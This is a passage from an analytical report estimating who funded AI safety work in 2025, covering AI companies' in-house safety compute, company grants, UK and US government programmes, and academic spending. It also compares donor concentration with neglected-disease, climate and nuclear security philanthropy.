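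The second number is the part of the bill that went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If 60% is about right for 2025 too, Anthropic's safety computing that year came to

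$7 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = $252 million.

The 6% is the weakest part of this calculation. It covers only about a week, a year after the period being estimated, and one large training run that week would have lowered it. Anthropic also did the classification itself. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such metrics from inside, which could eventually produce a series of independently checked figures.

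In a post about slowing AI development, Anthropic has a reason to show that safety gets a decent share of its resources, while in a stock offering it has a reason to look like a normal business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

These figures also show why McAleese's multiplier no longer works. The same two percentages give about $16 million of safety computing for 2023, roughly what he estimated for Anthropic's whole safety effort. By 2025, a safety team of 100 people would have been using about $2.5 million of computing per person, which a doubled salary would not cover.

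### Three cases for 2025

There seem to be no public figures for the current number of safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or for what those staff earn, and no equivalent of the 6% for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The table uses assumptions for all of these. Only the three rows on Anthropic's computing are based on published numbers.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
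| Safety staff at each company | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per person, without research computing | $0.6 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic's computing bill | $6 billion | $7 billion | $8 billion |
| Part used for research and development | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Part of that used for safety | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Safety computing at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind | None counted | Half of Anthropic's each | Same as Anthropic's each |
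| **Anthropic's safety spending** | $120 million | $352 million | $780 million |
| **OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, each** | $30 million | $226 million | $780 million |
| **All three** | $180 million | $804 million | $2,340 million |

The middle cost of $1 million per person corresponds to pay of about $770,000 plus McAleese's 30% for taxes and benefits. As with gifts of shares, pay in shares should count at its value on the day the employee gets it.

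The low and high totals are extreme because every input moves in the same direction at once. Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which inputs affect the total most.

| Input changed | Total for the three companies |
|---|---|
| Safety's part of research computing, 3% to 9% | $550–1,060 million |
| Other two companies' safety computing, from none to the same as Anthropic's | $550–1,060 million |
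| Safety staff at each company, 50 to 200 | $650–1,100 million |
| Cost per person, $0.6–1.5 million | $680–950 million |
| Anthropic's computing bill, $6–8 billion | $730–880 million |
| Research and development's part of the bill, 50% to 67% | $720–860 million |

Safety computing takes up the top two rows, and staff numbers are close behind. One percentage each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would narrow the range more than better salary data would.

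### What counts as safety work inside a company

One can defend almost any total by changing the definition of safety spending. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would treat everything an AI company does as work on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. Under that rule, in-house safety spending is zero. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who took this to cover the whole company could count all $7 billion it spent on computing in 2025, which would be 93% of a total that also included philanthropy.

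The purpose test used for grants gives a more sensible answer. Inside a company, it means asking whether the company would pay for the work if it cared only about selling its products.

Training that makes products better behaved is the most disputed case. The team described on Anthropic's *Alignment* page studies the risks of AI models and also develops the persona of Claude, the company's AI assistant. McAleese counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among OpenAI's contributions to safety. This training also does much to make chatbots pleasant to use.

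This work arguably counts as safety spending because a model that deceives its users is a bad product now and could be dangerous once it is much more capable, so the same research addresses both problems. However, any company selling a chatbot would arguably pay for most of it anyway. A reasonable compromise is to count research into new training methods and tests for dangerous behaviour, but not work on tone and helpfulness. If half of Anthropic's 6% turned out to be product work, the low case's 3% would be the right figure.

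Security spending is easier to classify because the middle scope already includes security work funded by donors. Protecting a model's weights from theft should therefore count for companies too, but protecting customers' payment details shouldn't.

A company's safety spending should include teams that prevent misuse only if they deal with severe harms such as biological weapons, not spam. The computing these teams use can be easy to miss. For example, a filter that checks customers' requests runs whenever they use the product, so a company might record its cost under serving customers. Anthropic's 6% figure covers only research and development, so it may leave out such filters.

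Computing is at least measurable. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job they run, with the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the model and the kind of work. Auditors could then check how much computing went to capabilities. New chips do more per hour than old ones, so the log also has to weight the hours by chip type.

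Both proposals aim to slow AI development, so their definitions need adjusting before anyone uses them to measure funding. Westover and Sheffield would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. That makes sense for a limit on development, since companies would have a strong reason to relabel their work, but it understates safety spending. They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible, which in a measure of funding would leave out the salaries of researchers who work mostly on theory.

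Dean and Larsen think good auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That error is small for their purpose, but if it applies to the same base as Anthropic's estimate, it is as large as the whole safety share.

Counting part of the cost of training the models that safety teams study would greatly increase total safety spending. It is better to count only the computing the teams use themselves, because the company would have trained the models anyway.

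### Company grants and donated computing

Companies also fund outside researchers, and this money is much closer to philanthropy. The table leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's money and the Anthropic founders' pledges because the foundation and the founders count as separate donors. It also leaves out company contributions to the UK's Alignment Project, which are counted under government programmes. Most of the details come from Manifund.

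| Programme | Announced value | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, December 2023 | 2024, when McAleese's data show $9.9 million |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, October 2023 | Mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| Joint call on the safety of interacting AI agents, with Google DeepMind and Google.org among five funders | Up to $10 million, 2026 | No awards by 1 November 2026 |
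| Mercor AI Safety Fund | $5 million, September 2026 | From 2026 |
| NVIDIA's computing for British research on AI agents | "Valued at $250 million", October 2026 | Over five years |

OpenAI opened the Superalignment grants to university groups, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. The grants funded research on problems such as how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

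Only the AI Safety Fund clearly made grants in 2025. If half of its money went out that year, it gave about $5 million, or 1% of the philanthropic total, and some of that came from foundations and Jaan Tallinn. Outside grants therefore make almost no difference to the 2025 shares. The AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down.

Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI companies, offers its money only to institutions in the US and UK. Its $5 million covers researchers' hours, conference costs, and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Mercor sets the price of those experts' time. NVIDIA's gift raises the same problem on a larger scale, because NVIDIA also sets the price of what it gives.

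List price usually overstates the value of donated computing. Suppose NVIDIA's computing would sell for $250 million at list price and costs $100 million to provide. If the machines would otherwise have been idle, the company gives up at most $100 million. If it could have sold the time to a large customer at a 30% discount, it gives up $175 million. The gift may also be worth less than list price to the researchers, since few university groups given $1 million in cash would spend all of it on computing. If the price of computing falls over the five years, an hour delivered in 2031 will be worth less than one delivered in 2026.

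A shortage of chips has the opposite effect, because some researchers couldn't buy the same computing at any price. A practical rule is to value donated computing at the best price a similar buyer could get in the year of use, and to list it in a separate column. Using the invented numbers above, NVIDIA's gift would be worth $20–50 million a year, at most a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

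### Whether company money belongs in the same total

One reason to leave out in-house spending is that outside groups can't apply for it. If Good Ventures stopped funding a nonprofit, $800 million of salaries and computing at three companies would not replace the grant. The companies also direct the work and can end it or decide not to publish it. The philanthropic total is therefore the better basis for measuring how vulnerable nonprofits are to losing one donor.

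The argument for including companies' safety spending is that their teams do a lot of the research. McAleese credits Anthropic with important work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and DeepMind with work on systems that learn the wrong goal. A measure that leaves out these teams overstates how much of the field's work depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Companies and donor-funded organizations also compete for the same researchers.

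These arguments are about different questions, so it is best to publish both totals and say what each is for. The wider total suits questions about who shapes safety research as a whole. It is also easy to add to a table of donors and deciders, because a company both funds and chooses its in-house research.

### The 2025 shares with companies included

The table adds the three cases to the middle-scope philanthropic total of $507 million. It keeps the earlier assumption that many small donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's money.

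| | Philanthropy only | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $507 million | $687 million | $1,311 million | $2,847 million |
| Good Ventures' share | 55% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving's share, if it counts as one donor | 69% | 51% | 27% | 12% |
| Anthropic's share | – | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| Effective number of funders | 3.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

Good Ventures remains the largest funder in the low case. In the middle case, Anthropic passes it and almost exactly ties with Coefficient Giving, though the tie is a coincidence of the chosen inputs. In the high case, all three companies spend more than twice as much as either Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving.

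Adding the companies' spending makes funding less concentrated in every case. The effective number of funders is highest in the middle case, where several funders are of similar size. It is lower in the high case because the three companies supply 82% of the money, so the other funders add little to it.

Anthropic probably spent more on safety than Good Ventures did in 2025. With $100 million of staff costs and $4.2 billion of research computing, it needed to use 4.3% of that computing for safety to pass Good Ventures, and 6% to match Coefficient Giving. In July 2026 the share was 6%. The conclusion would be wrong if the share was much lower in 2025, or if a lot of the 6% was product work.

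Counting only technical work raises the companies' share, because nearly all the in-house spending counted here is technical while much of the philanthropic money isn't. If half of the other funders' AI money was technical, philanthropic funding for technical work was about $242 million in 2025. Good Ventures then accounts for 30% of the technical total in the low case and Anthropic for 28%. In the middle case, Anthropic accounts for 34% and Good Ventures for 12%.

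Anthropic's spending on safety computing is likely to stay close to Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2026. If Anthropic's computing costs in the fourth quarter match those in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. Applying the same two percentages would give just over $1 billion for safety computing, almost the same as Coefficient Giving's expected commitments.

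## Adding government and academic money

Governments probably spent between $115 million and $210 million on AI safety in 2025, well below the middle estimate of $804 million for three AI companies. The largest public budget was that of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which planned to spend £66 million, or about $88 million. Adding that budget alone to the philanthropic total of $507 million lowers Good Ventures' share from 55% to 47%.

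Conversions for 2025 and later use $1.33 to the pound, the rate implied by Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which gives £15 million as $20 million.

### The public programmes

| Programme | Published sum | Period | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | Year to March 2026, then four more years | Mostly its own staff |
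| Alignment Project, run by AISI | Over £27 million, pooled | First round, 2025–26 | Researchers in any country |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Opened March 2025 | Researchers and nonprofits in any country |
| ARIA, including Safeguarded AI | £184 million for the whole agency | Year to March 2026 | Varies by programme |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy | 2023 and 2024 | US universities and nonprofits |
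| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Year to September 2026 | Mostly its own staff |
| AI Forge, run by DARPA and the NSF | No total; $1.5 million limit per project in the first cycle | From 2026 | US universities and military academies |

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its April allocations, DSIT (2025) described the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, so the whole budget passes the purpose test. The later figures are planned spending from *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025). DSIT can move money between years and warns that its final spending may not match these figures.

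AISI keeps most of its money in-house. DSIT's annual report (2026) put AISI's technical staff at over 100. AISI's funding therefore comes to at most £660,000 ($880,000) per technical employee, which also has to cover other staff, computing and grants. This is not far below the $1 million per person assumed for AI companies.

UK AISI says its outside grants total more than £15 million but doesn't give a period. If £15 million had come from a single year's budget, it would be 23% of the £66 million. The grants include 20 awards for protecting infrastructure and public systems, which AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists at up to £200,000 each. They also include the Challenge Fund, and Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports the same limit per project. Both schemes presumably come out of AISI's own budget, so adding them to the £66 million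 would count that money twice.

The Alignment Project is harder to place because only part of it is public money. It started at £15 million with nine backers, listed in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. By February 2026 it had grown to over £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At least a fifth of the pool therefore came from a company. The current list in AISI's *The Alignment Project* has 16 backers:

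- five government bodies, from the UK, Canada and Australia
- the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research
- four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic)
- six foundations, funds and investors, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

Nobody has published the other 15 amounts. The project also offers cloud computing and venture capital, and it isn't clear whether the £27 million includes either.

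The project's date is uncertain too. AISI dates the grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, to 2025. But the government announced the first 60 on 20 February 2026, so under the approval rule they probably belong to 2026.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. DSIT's tables give only the agency's whole budget of £184 million, most of which pays for research in other fields. Counting all of it as AI safety funding would nearly quadruple the UK total.

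### US programmes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Three sources describe its funding for the 2026 financial year slightly differently. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to the congressional committees that set budgets, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement and allocated $10 million of it to CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the actual wording, "up to $10,000,000", which makes the sum a ceiling. A slide in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts the centre's current funding at $11.0 million.

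NIST has asked for $28.0 million for 2027. It says the extra money would speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and would support "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Some of that increase would fail the purpose test, even if CAISI's existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities pass.

AI Forge is closer to academic safety research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set it up with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and announced it in June 2026. It funds work on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control, and making them resistant to attack. Donors fund the same subjects to prevent catastrophes, but DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) presents the research mainly as a way for industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster, especially for national security. A coder could reasonably include the programme or leave it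 out, so it needs its own row.

DARPA gives no total budget for AI Forge. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public site, lists a limit of $1.5 million for each twelve-month project in the first cycle, with a new call roughly every six months. If each cycle funded ten projects at that limit, they would cost about $30 million a year. The actual cost would be higher because the project budgets exclude computing. None of this spending affects the 2025 figures.

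### Announced sums and yearly spending

Governments usually announce one large sum for several years, and sometimes don't say how many. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI. At the exchange rate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, this was about $127 million, more than the $80 million that philanthropists gave that year. Counting all of it in 2023 would cut Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 22%, or to 38% if it were spread over three years.

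The UK's October 2026 budget package raises the same problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million but gives no yearly split. If the money comes on top of the existing plan and is spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, that year's budget will be £180 million.

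The package also shows why a government's label isn't enough to classify its spending. The Treasury lists four items totalling £415 million under "AI Security", and only £120 million (29%) is for AISI. The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The other two use AI to strengthen cyber defences. Much of this spending would probably fall outside the middle scope because it uses AI only as a tool. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, which belong in the column for donated computing.

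The UK's financial year runs from April to March and the US government's from October to September, so calendar 2025 includes nine months of AISI's £66 million and three months of CAISI's 2026 funding. The totals below assume that each agency spent evenly across its financial year.

### Estimating academic spending from researchers' time

Universities also pay for safety research through ordinary salaries, studentships and general science grants that no AI safety programme lists. One way to estimate this is to start from the inputs:

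number of researchers × share of their time × yearly cost × share that donors don't fund.

McAleese modeled this academic contribution and estimated it at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The lower figure includes only academics connected to effective altruism, while the upper one also includes everyone else whose work contributes to AI safety. His best guess, which he calls conservative, is $1 million a year.

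More than 200 people list "AI Safety" on their Google Scholar profiles, though many of them work at companies or nonprofits. Suppose 100 are academics who spend half their time on safety, and each costs a university $200,000 a year. Their safety work would add $10 million a year to the funding estimate, or $5 million if donors already pay for half of it.

Suppose each of the 100 professors supervises three doctoral students who work only on safety. In 2022 the UK's main public research funder offered about $150 million for doctoral centres in AI, enough for at least 500 four-year studentships, or up to $75,000 per student per year. At that rate, the 300 students would add $22.5 million, raising the total from $10 million to $32.5 million. Excluding the half that donors fund leaves about $16 million. Counting only professors would therefore leave out most of the cost.

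The doctoral centres also show that little of a general programme's funding may count towards the total. They cover AI for health, farming, defence and the creative industries as well as "responsible and trustworthy AI". The total should include only the funding for students who chose a safety topic, and the programme's headline sum doesn't show how many did.

### Estimating it from papers

The other method estimates funding from published papers. A researcher collects a year's safety papers by university authors, notes the funders named in the acknowledgements, and multiplies the number of papers by an average cost per paper.

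Suppose a search finds 1,000 papers that cost an average of $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. Of these, 400 list only public funders, 100 list only philanthropic ones, 200 list both and 300 list none. Splitting the cost of the jointly funded papers equally gives public funders $50 million and donors $20 million. The remaining $30 million might have come from general university budgets, companies or donors, so the public total is between $50 million and $80 million.

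This method finds people missing from a list of known safety researchers, and it gives direct evidence of who paid. The average cost per paper is its weakest input, because a theory paper may need little beyond a few months of one person's salary, while an experiment on large models may need a lot of computing. When a paper cites a grant number, the researcher can look up the award and divide it among the papers that cite it, instead of using an average.

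Acknowledgements also tend to overstate some funders' contributions, since a laboratory may credit the same large grant in every paper it publishes. A paper from 2025 may reflect a grant from 2022, so an estimate based on papers should lag the grant data it is combined with by a year or more.

Both methods depend on what counts as a safety paper or a safety researcher. A search for papers about catastrophic risk would produce a very different total from a search that includes all work on robustness.

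### The discount on loosely related work

Academics do a lot of research on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning without catastrophic risks in mind, but some of it is still useful for preventing them. McAleese cites earlier rough estimates in which academia contributed about as much to AI safety as effective altruism did, even with this work heavily discounted.

Good Ventures' share of AI safety funding depends largely on the discount applied to loosely related academic research. The table assumes that the world's universities spend $1 billion a year on such research, about as much as the NSF spends on all of computer science. It shows Good Ventures' 2025 share when different fractions of that sum count as AI safety funding.

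| Fraction counted | Amount added | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 55% |
| 1% | $10 million | 54% |
| 10% | $100 million | 46% |
| 50% | $500 million | 28% |

Nobody has a good way to choose between 1% and 10%, and the size of the pool is just as uncertain as the fraction.

The discount is also inconsistent with the philanthropic total, because it is based on how useful the research is, whereas the total relies on the purpose test. Discounting professors' work but not that of Coefficient Giving's grantees would make universities look less important than they are. Someone would have to judge the value of each grant to apply the discount to everyone.

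The purpose test is also the better choice for universities, but whose purpose matters depends on who chose the research subject. If a government programme sets the subject, the programme's purpose decides whether the money counts, and if a professor on a general grant chooses it, the professor's purpose does. Under this rule, most research on making image classifiers robust would not count. For a professor who spends a third of the week on deceptive AI because of the risk, a third of their cost would count.

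### Money that could appear twice

McAleese is "pretty sure" that most of the academic safety groups he lists get their money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave one of his examples, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, $11 million over five years. That is $2.2 million a year, more than twice his best guess for all the academic safety research that such funders don't pay for. Counting the centre's staff as university spending would therefore count this money twice.

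His 2023 total of $11 million contains a smaller overlap. It combines his $1 million with $10 million from the NSF, but a quarter of the NSF programme's money came from Open Philanthropy. If that share was the same in both years, the non-philanthropic total was $8.5 million.

Public funders can also overlap with each other. An academic estimate based on staff time would include researchers paid by the NSF programme or the Alignment Project, so the analyst should remove those researchers or leave out the programmes. If a pool has both public and private backers, the attribution formula can divide it among them once their amounts are known.

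### The 2025 shares with public and academic money included

The table combines published budgets with assumptions, which are necessary for every entry except AISI. The low case includes only money that clearly belongs in 2025, and the high case adds nearly all the money that might belong there.

| Money added to philanthropy, 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, planned budget | $88 million | $88 million |
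| Safeguarded AI, at 5% or 10% of ARIA's budget | $12 million | $25 million |
| Alignment Project, excluding OpenAI's part | $0 | $29 million |
| US CAISI | $5 million | $11 million |
| NSF programme, spread over three years | $0 | $5 million |
| The EU, Canada, Australia and others (placeholder) | $10 million | $50 million |
| Other academic research, from McAleese's range | $0.2 million | $64 million |
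| **Total added** | **$115 million** | **$272 million** |

The high case is almost certainly too high for the Alignment Project, because it assumes that none of the remaining £21.4 million came from AISI's own budget, from ARIA or from philanthropic funders already in the total. The NSF row leaves out the quarter of the funding that came from Open Philanthropy. The placeholder for other governments is the least reliable number in the table, and their official budgets should replace it.

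| | Philanthropy only | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $507 million | $622 million | $779 million |
| Good Ventures' share | 55% | 45% | 36% |
| Coefficient Giving's share, if it counts as one donor | 69% | 56% | 45% |
| UK government's share, through AISI and ARIA | – | 16% | 15% |
| Effective number of funders | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Good Ventures is still the largest funder in both cases, but it now supplies less than half of the money. Only $55 million of public spending is enough to bring its share below half, so the result would hold even if AISI spent a third less than planned. The result depends more on the assumption that other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's money. If all of that money came from Good Ventures, public and academic funding would have to exceed $195 million to bring its share below half.

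The UK government becomes the second-largest funder, ahead of Longview, which directed $60 million for its clients. AISI and ARIA count as one donor here because the UK government funds both. A table of who decides where the money goes would list them separately, since each chooses its own projects.

The amount of academic funding is uncertain, but it has little effect on Good Ventures' share. Removing all $64 million of it from the high case raises that share from 36% to 39%. McAleese's range describes 2023, and doubling its upper end to allow for growth would lower the share to 33%. Only a much more generous discount, like the 50% in the earlier table, would give universities a large part of the total.

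If the total also included the middle estimate of companies' in-house spending, Good Ventures' share would be 18–20%. Its share of company and philanthropic spending alone is 21%, so adding public money lowers it only slightly.

### What a nonprofit can do with the wider total

A nonprofit can't apply for most of the money that lowers Good Ventures' share from 55% to 36%, just as it can't apply for companies' in-house spending. A more useful total for a nonprofit includes only the public money that outsiders could receive. For 2025, this might mean the Challenge Fund and AISI's 20 smaller awards, together worth up to $12 million. Adding them to philanthropy lowers Good Ventures' share to 54%. Adding the whole Alignment Project as well lowers it to 51%, which generously assumes that all of the project's money was new in 2025.

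The grants are also small compared with those of the largest donor. The Alignment Project's maximum grant of £1 million is about 6% of the $22.7 million that Epoch AI received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The project's entire first round was only about $13 million larger than that one instalment.

Eligibility for public money matters as much as the amount, so a dataset that includes this money needs a column for who can apply. A researcher can then recalculate the shares for a British think tank or an American university laboratory. DSIT opened the Challenge Fund to nonprofits in any country and gave priority to work that would not otherwise happen. The NSF programme accepted nonprofits only if they were American. AI Forge doesn't accept nonprofits as lead applicants, though a university can bring in outside partners with the administrator's approval. It also requires the principal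 investigator to be a US citizen or permanent resident.

Public programmes can also disappear quickly. In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. AISI now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 and that it expects to run further academic grant programmes instead. A nonprofit that had planned to replace a donor's money with a grant from the second round would have had to find other funding.

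## Comparing AI safety with other fields that depend on donors

Good Ventures supplied about 55% of philanthropic AI safety funding in 2025. The largest donors in other fields have supplied both much larger and much smaller shares. The Gates Foundation supplied 83% of philanthropic funding for research on neglected diseases in 2023, and the Bezos Earth Fund supplied about 17% of foundation giving on climate change in 2021. These percentages may count different kinds of money and donors, which would make them harder to compare.

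### What makes a comparison fair

Open Philanthropy's share of funding for farmed animal advocacy depends heavily on how the field is defined. Its staff once estimated that it paid for about a quarter of this advocacy worldwide, including work on alternative proteins and veganism, but half to two-thirds of the advocacy they considered evidence-based or in line with effective altruism. The 55% for AI safety is more comparable to the second estimate, because it leaves out most work on AI ethics and public-interest AI.

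Comparisons between fields should also define a donor the same way. The Gates Foundation owns its money and chooses its grants, so its 83% share is comparable to Good Ventures' 55% when measuring who provides the money, or to Coefficient Giving's 69% when measuring who chooses the grants.

Funding counts also differ in which year they assign a grant to. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), the ClimateWorks Foundation's yearly count of climate philanthropy, records payments by year where possible, so a $50 million gift paid over ten years would count as $5 million a year. The 55% figure for AI safety counts grants when they are approved. It would be about 50% if Coefficient Giving's grants were spread over two years.

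Three other fields have enough published data to calculate a donor's share of funding. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) presents the results of G-FINDER, a yearly survey of who pays to develop drugs, vaccines and other products for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) uses a grants database from the Peace and Security Funders Group and the data charity Candid. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* reports total foundation giving and how much of it came from the Bezos Earth Fund.

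| Field and year | Philanthropic total | Largest funder's share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | $507 million | Good Ventures, about 55% (Coefficient Giving, 69%) | Grant lists and funders' own totals |
| Neglected-disease research, 2023 | $929 million | Gates Foundation, 83% | Yearly survey of funders |
| Nuclear security, 2014–2020 average | $47 million | MacArthur Foundation, 32% | Grants database |
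| Climate change, foundations only, 2021 | $3.1 billion | Bezos Earth Fund, 17% | Data from foundations and public records |
| Farmed animal advocacy, undated | No figure | Open Philanthropy, about 25% | Staff estimate |

The table omits biosecurity because there seems to be no published total for the field's funding. Coefficient Giving reports its own biosecurity grants, but its share can't be calculated without that total.

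The Bezos Earth Fund's share of climate giving depends on which total is used. Esmaeili and colleagues later put foundation giving for 2021 at $3.4 billion, which lowers the fund's share to 15%. Adding gifts from individuals raises the total to at least $7.5 billion and lowers the share to at most 7%. GeekWire's *The billionaires are in charge* reports that the fund gave $586 million that year instead of $519 million, but that figure covers environmental causes as well as climate.

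Another source supports a share of roughly this size. *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (Kavate and Harris, 2021) found that ten foundations supplied half of US climate funding and that the top five supplied 70% of that half. The top five therefore supplied 35% of the total and the next five supplied 15%. The largest foundation supplied at least 7%, which would be its share if the top five gave equal amounts. It supplied at most 23%, because the sixth-largest gave at least 3% and the other four in the top five each gave at least that much.

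### Counting governments as well as philanthropists

G-FINDER covers governments and companies too, so it shows exactly how the Gates Foundation's share shrinks as the total widens.

| Money counted, 2023 | Total | Gates Foundation's share | Largest funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $929 million | 83% | Gates Foundation |
| Philanthropy and governments | $3,551 million | 22% | US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 51% |
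| Philanthropy, governments and companies | $4,170 million | 19% | NIH, 44% |

Governments gave almost three times as much as philanthropists, so including them cuts the foundation's share by 61 percentage points. In AI safety, public and academic funding amounted to only about a quarter to a half of what philanthropists gave, so including it lowers Good Ventures' share by less, from 55% to between 36% and 45%.

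Neglected-disease research is still concentrated after this change, but around the US government instead, whose agencies together supplied 47% of the $4,170 million. If those agencies are counted as one funder, the effective number of funders rises from 1.4 for philanthropy alone to at most 3.9 for the whole field.

With companies and governments both included, the two fields look almost the same. The Gates Foundation has a 19% share, and Good Ventures has 18–20% using the middle estimate of AI companies' in-house spending. But that estimate is rough, and the low and high estimates would put Good Ventures' share between 9% and 35%. G-FINDER has much better company data because drug companies answer its survey. It combines their answers to protect confidentiality, which is why its "top three funders", with 77% of the money, are the NIH, the Gates Foundation and the entire drug industry.

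A funder can also dominate a category because the category is small. Unitaid, a global health agency, supplied 95% of the money from multilateral bodies in 2023 but 1% of the total.

In the G-FINDER survey, small drug companies' reported spending rose 22% in 2023, but most of the increase came from companies answering for the first time. Spending fell by nearly half among those that answered in both years. Impact Global Health therefore reports "participation-adjusted" changes alongside the headline changes. AI safety funding totals need the same adjustment whenever a funder such as Astralis publishes its first figure.

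The Gates Foundation pays for the survey, and Open Philanthropy has given its publisher core funding. This is a conflict of interest, though a funder that wanted to look less dominant would be unlikely to favor a reported share of 83%.

### What happened when MacArthur left nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on nuclear risks in 1984. Toma puts its grants at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of philanthropic funding for this work. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports grants of around $20 million a year from 2015. Adding the extra $5 million to both MacArthur's grants and the total raises its share to 38%. MacArthur itself estimated its share at around 45%.

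Part of this disagreement could come from the choice of years. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that cites the same funders' group, lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020. A foundation that gave $15 million in each year would have provided 18% of the 2018 total and 45% of the 2020 total. The 2020 total may also have been incomplete when the question's author copied it.

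In late 2020 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field and planned a final $30 million in grants to run until 2023. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* estimates that the exit reduced philanthropic funding to about $30 million a year. Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest philanthropic funder.

Carnegie's share is hard to measure from its press releases. Carnegie Corporation's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announces a sum equal to 27% of the estimated $30 million. But eight of the twenty grants, worth about $3 million, came from a consortium of several funders. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of the consortium's initial $10.2 million, according to Carnegie Corporation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). If it contributed the same fraction of the eight grants, Carnegie gave about $6.4 million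 of its own money, or 21%. Both percentages are rough, since Carnegie may have made other grants that year and the $30 million estimate is several years old.

The largest funder's share fell from somewhere between 32% and 45% to perhaps 21–27%, while the field lost about a third of its funding. A researcher who looked only at the share could wrongly conclude that the supply of donors had improved.

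Toma had expected a better outcome. Longview planned to give around $10 million a year, which would have been 24% of the field's $42 million. The largest share would have been about the same as Carnegie's estimated share, even though grantees would have had $12 million more each year.

To apply the same calculation to AI safety, suppose Good Ventures had given nothing in 2025 and every other donor had given what it actually gave. Total funding would have fallen from $507 million to about $226 million, and Longview, then the largest funder, would have provided about a quarter of it. The effective number of donors would have tripled, from 3 to about 9, even though the field would have lost more than half its funding. Any report that the largest donor's share has fallen should therefore also give total funding in dollars.

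Nuclear security also has a misleading government total. Toma contrasts philanthropists' giving with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends on nuclear weapons. Combining the two would reduce MacArthur's share to about 0.02%, but most of the government's spending pays for the weapons themselves, so it fails the purpose test for the same reason that an AI company's whole budget does.

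### Testing Coefficient Giving's climate comparison

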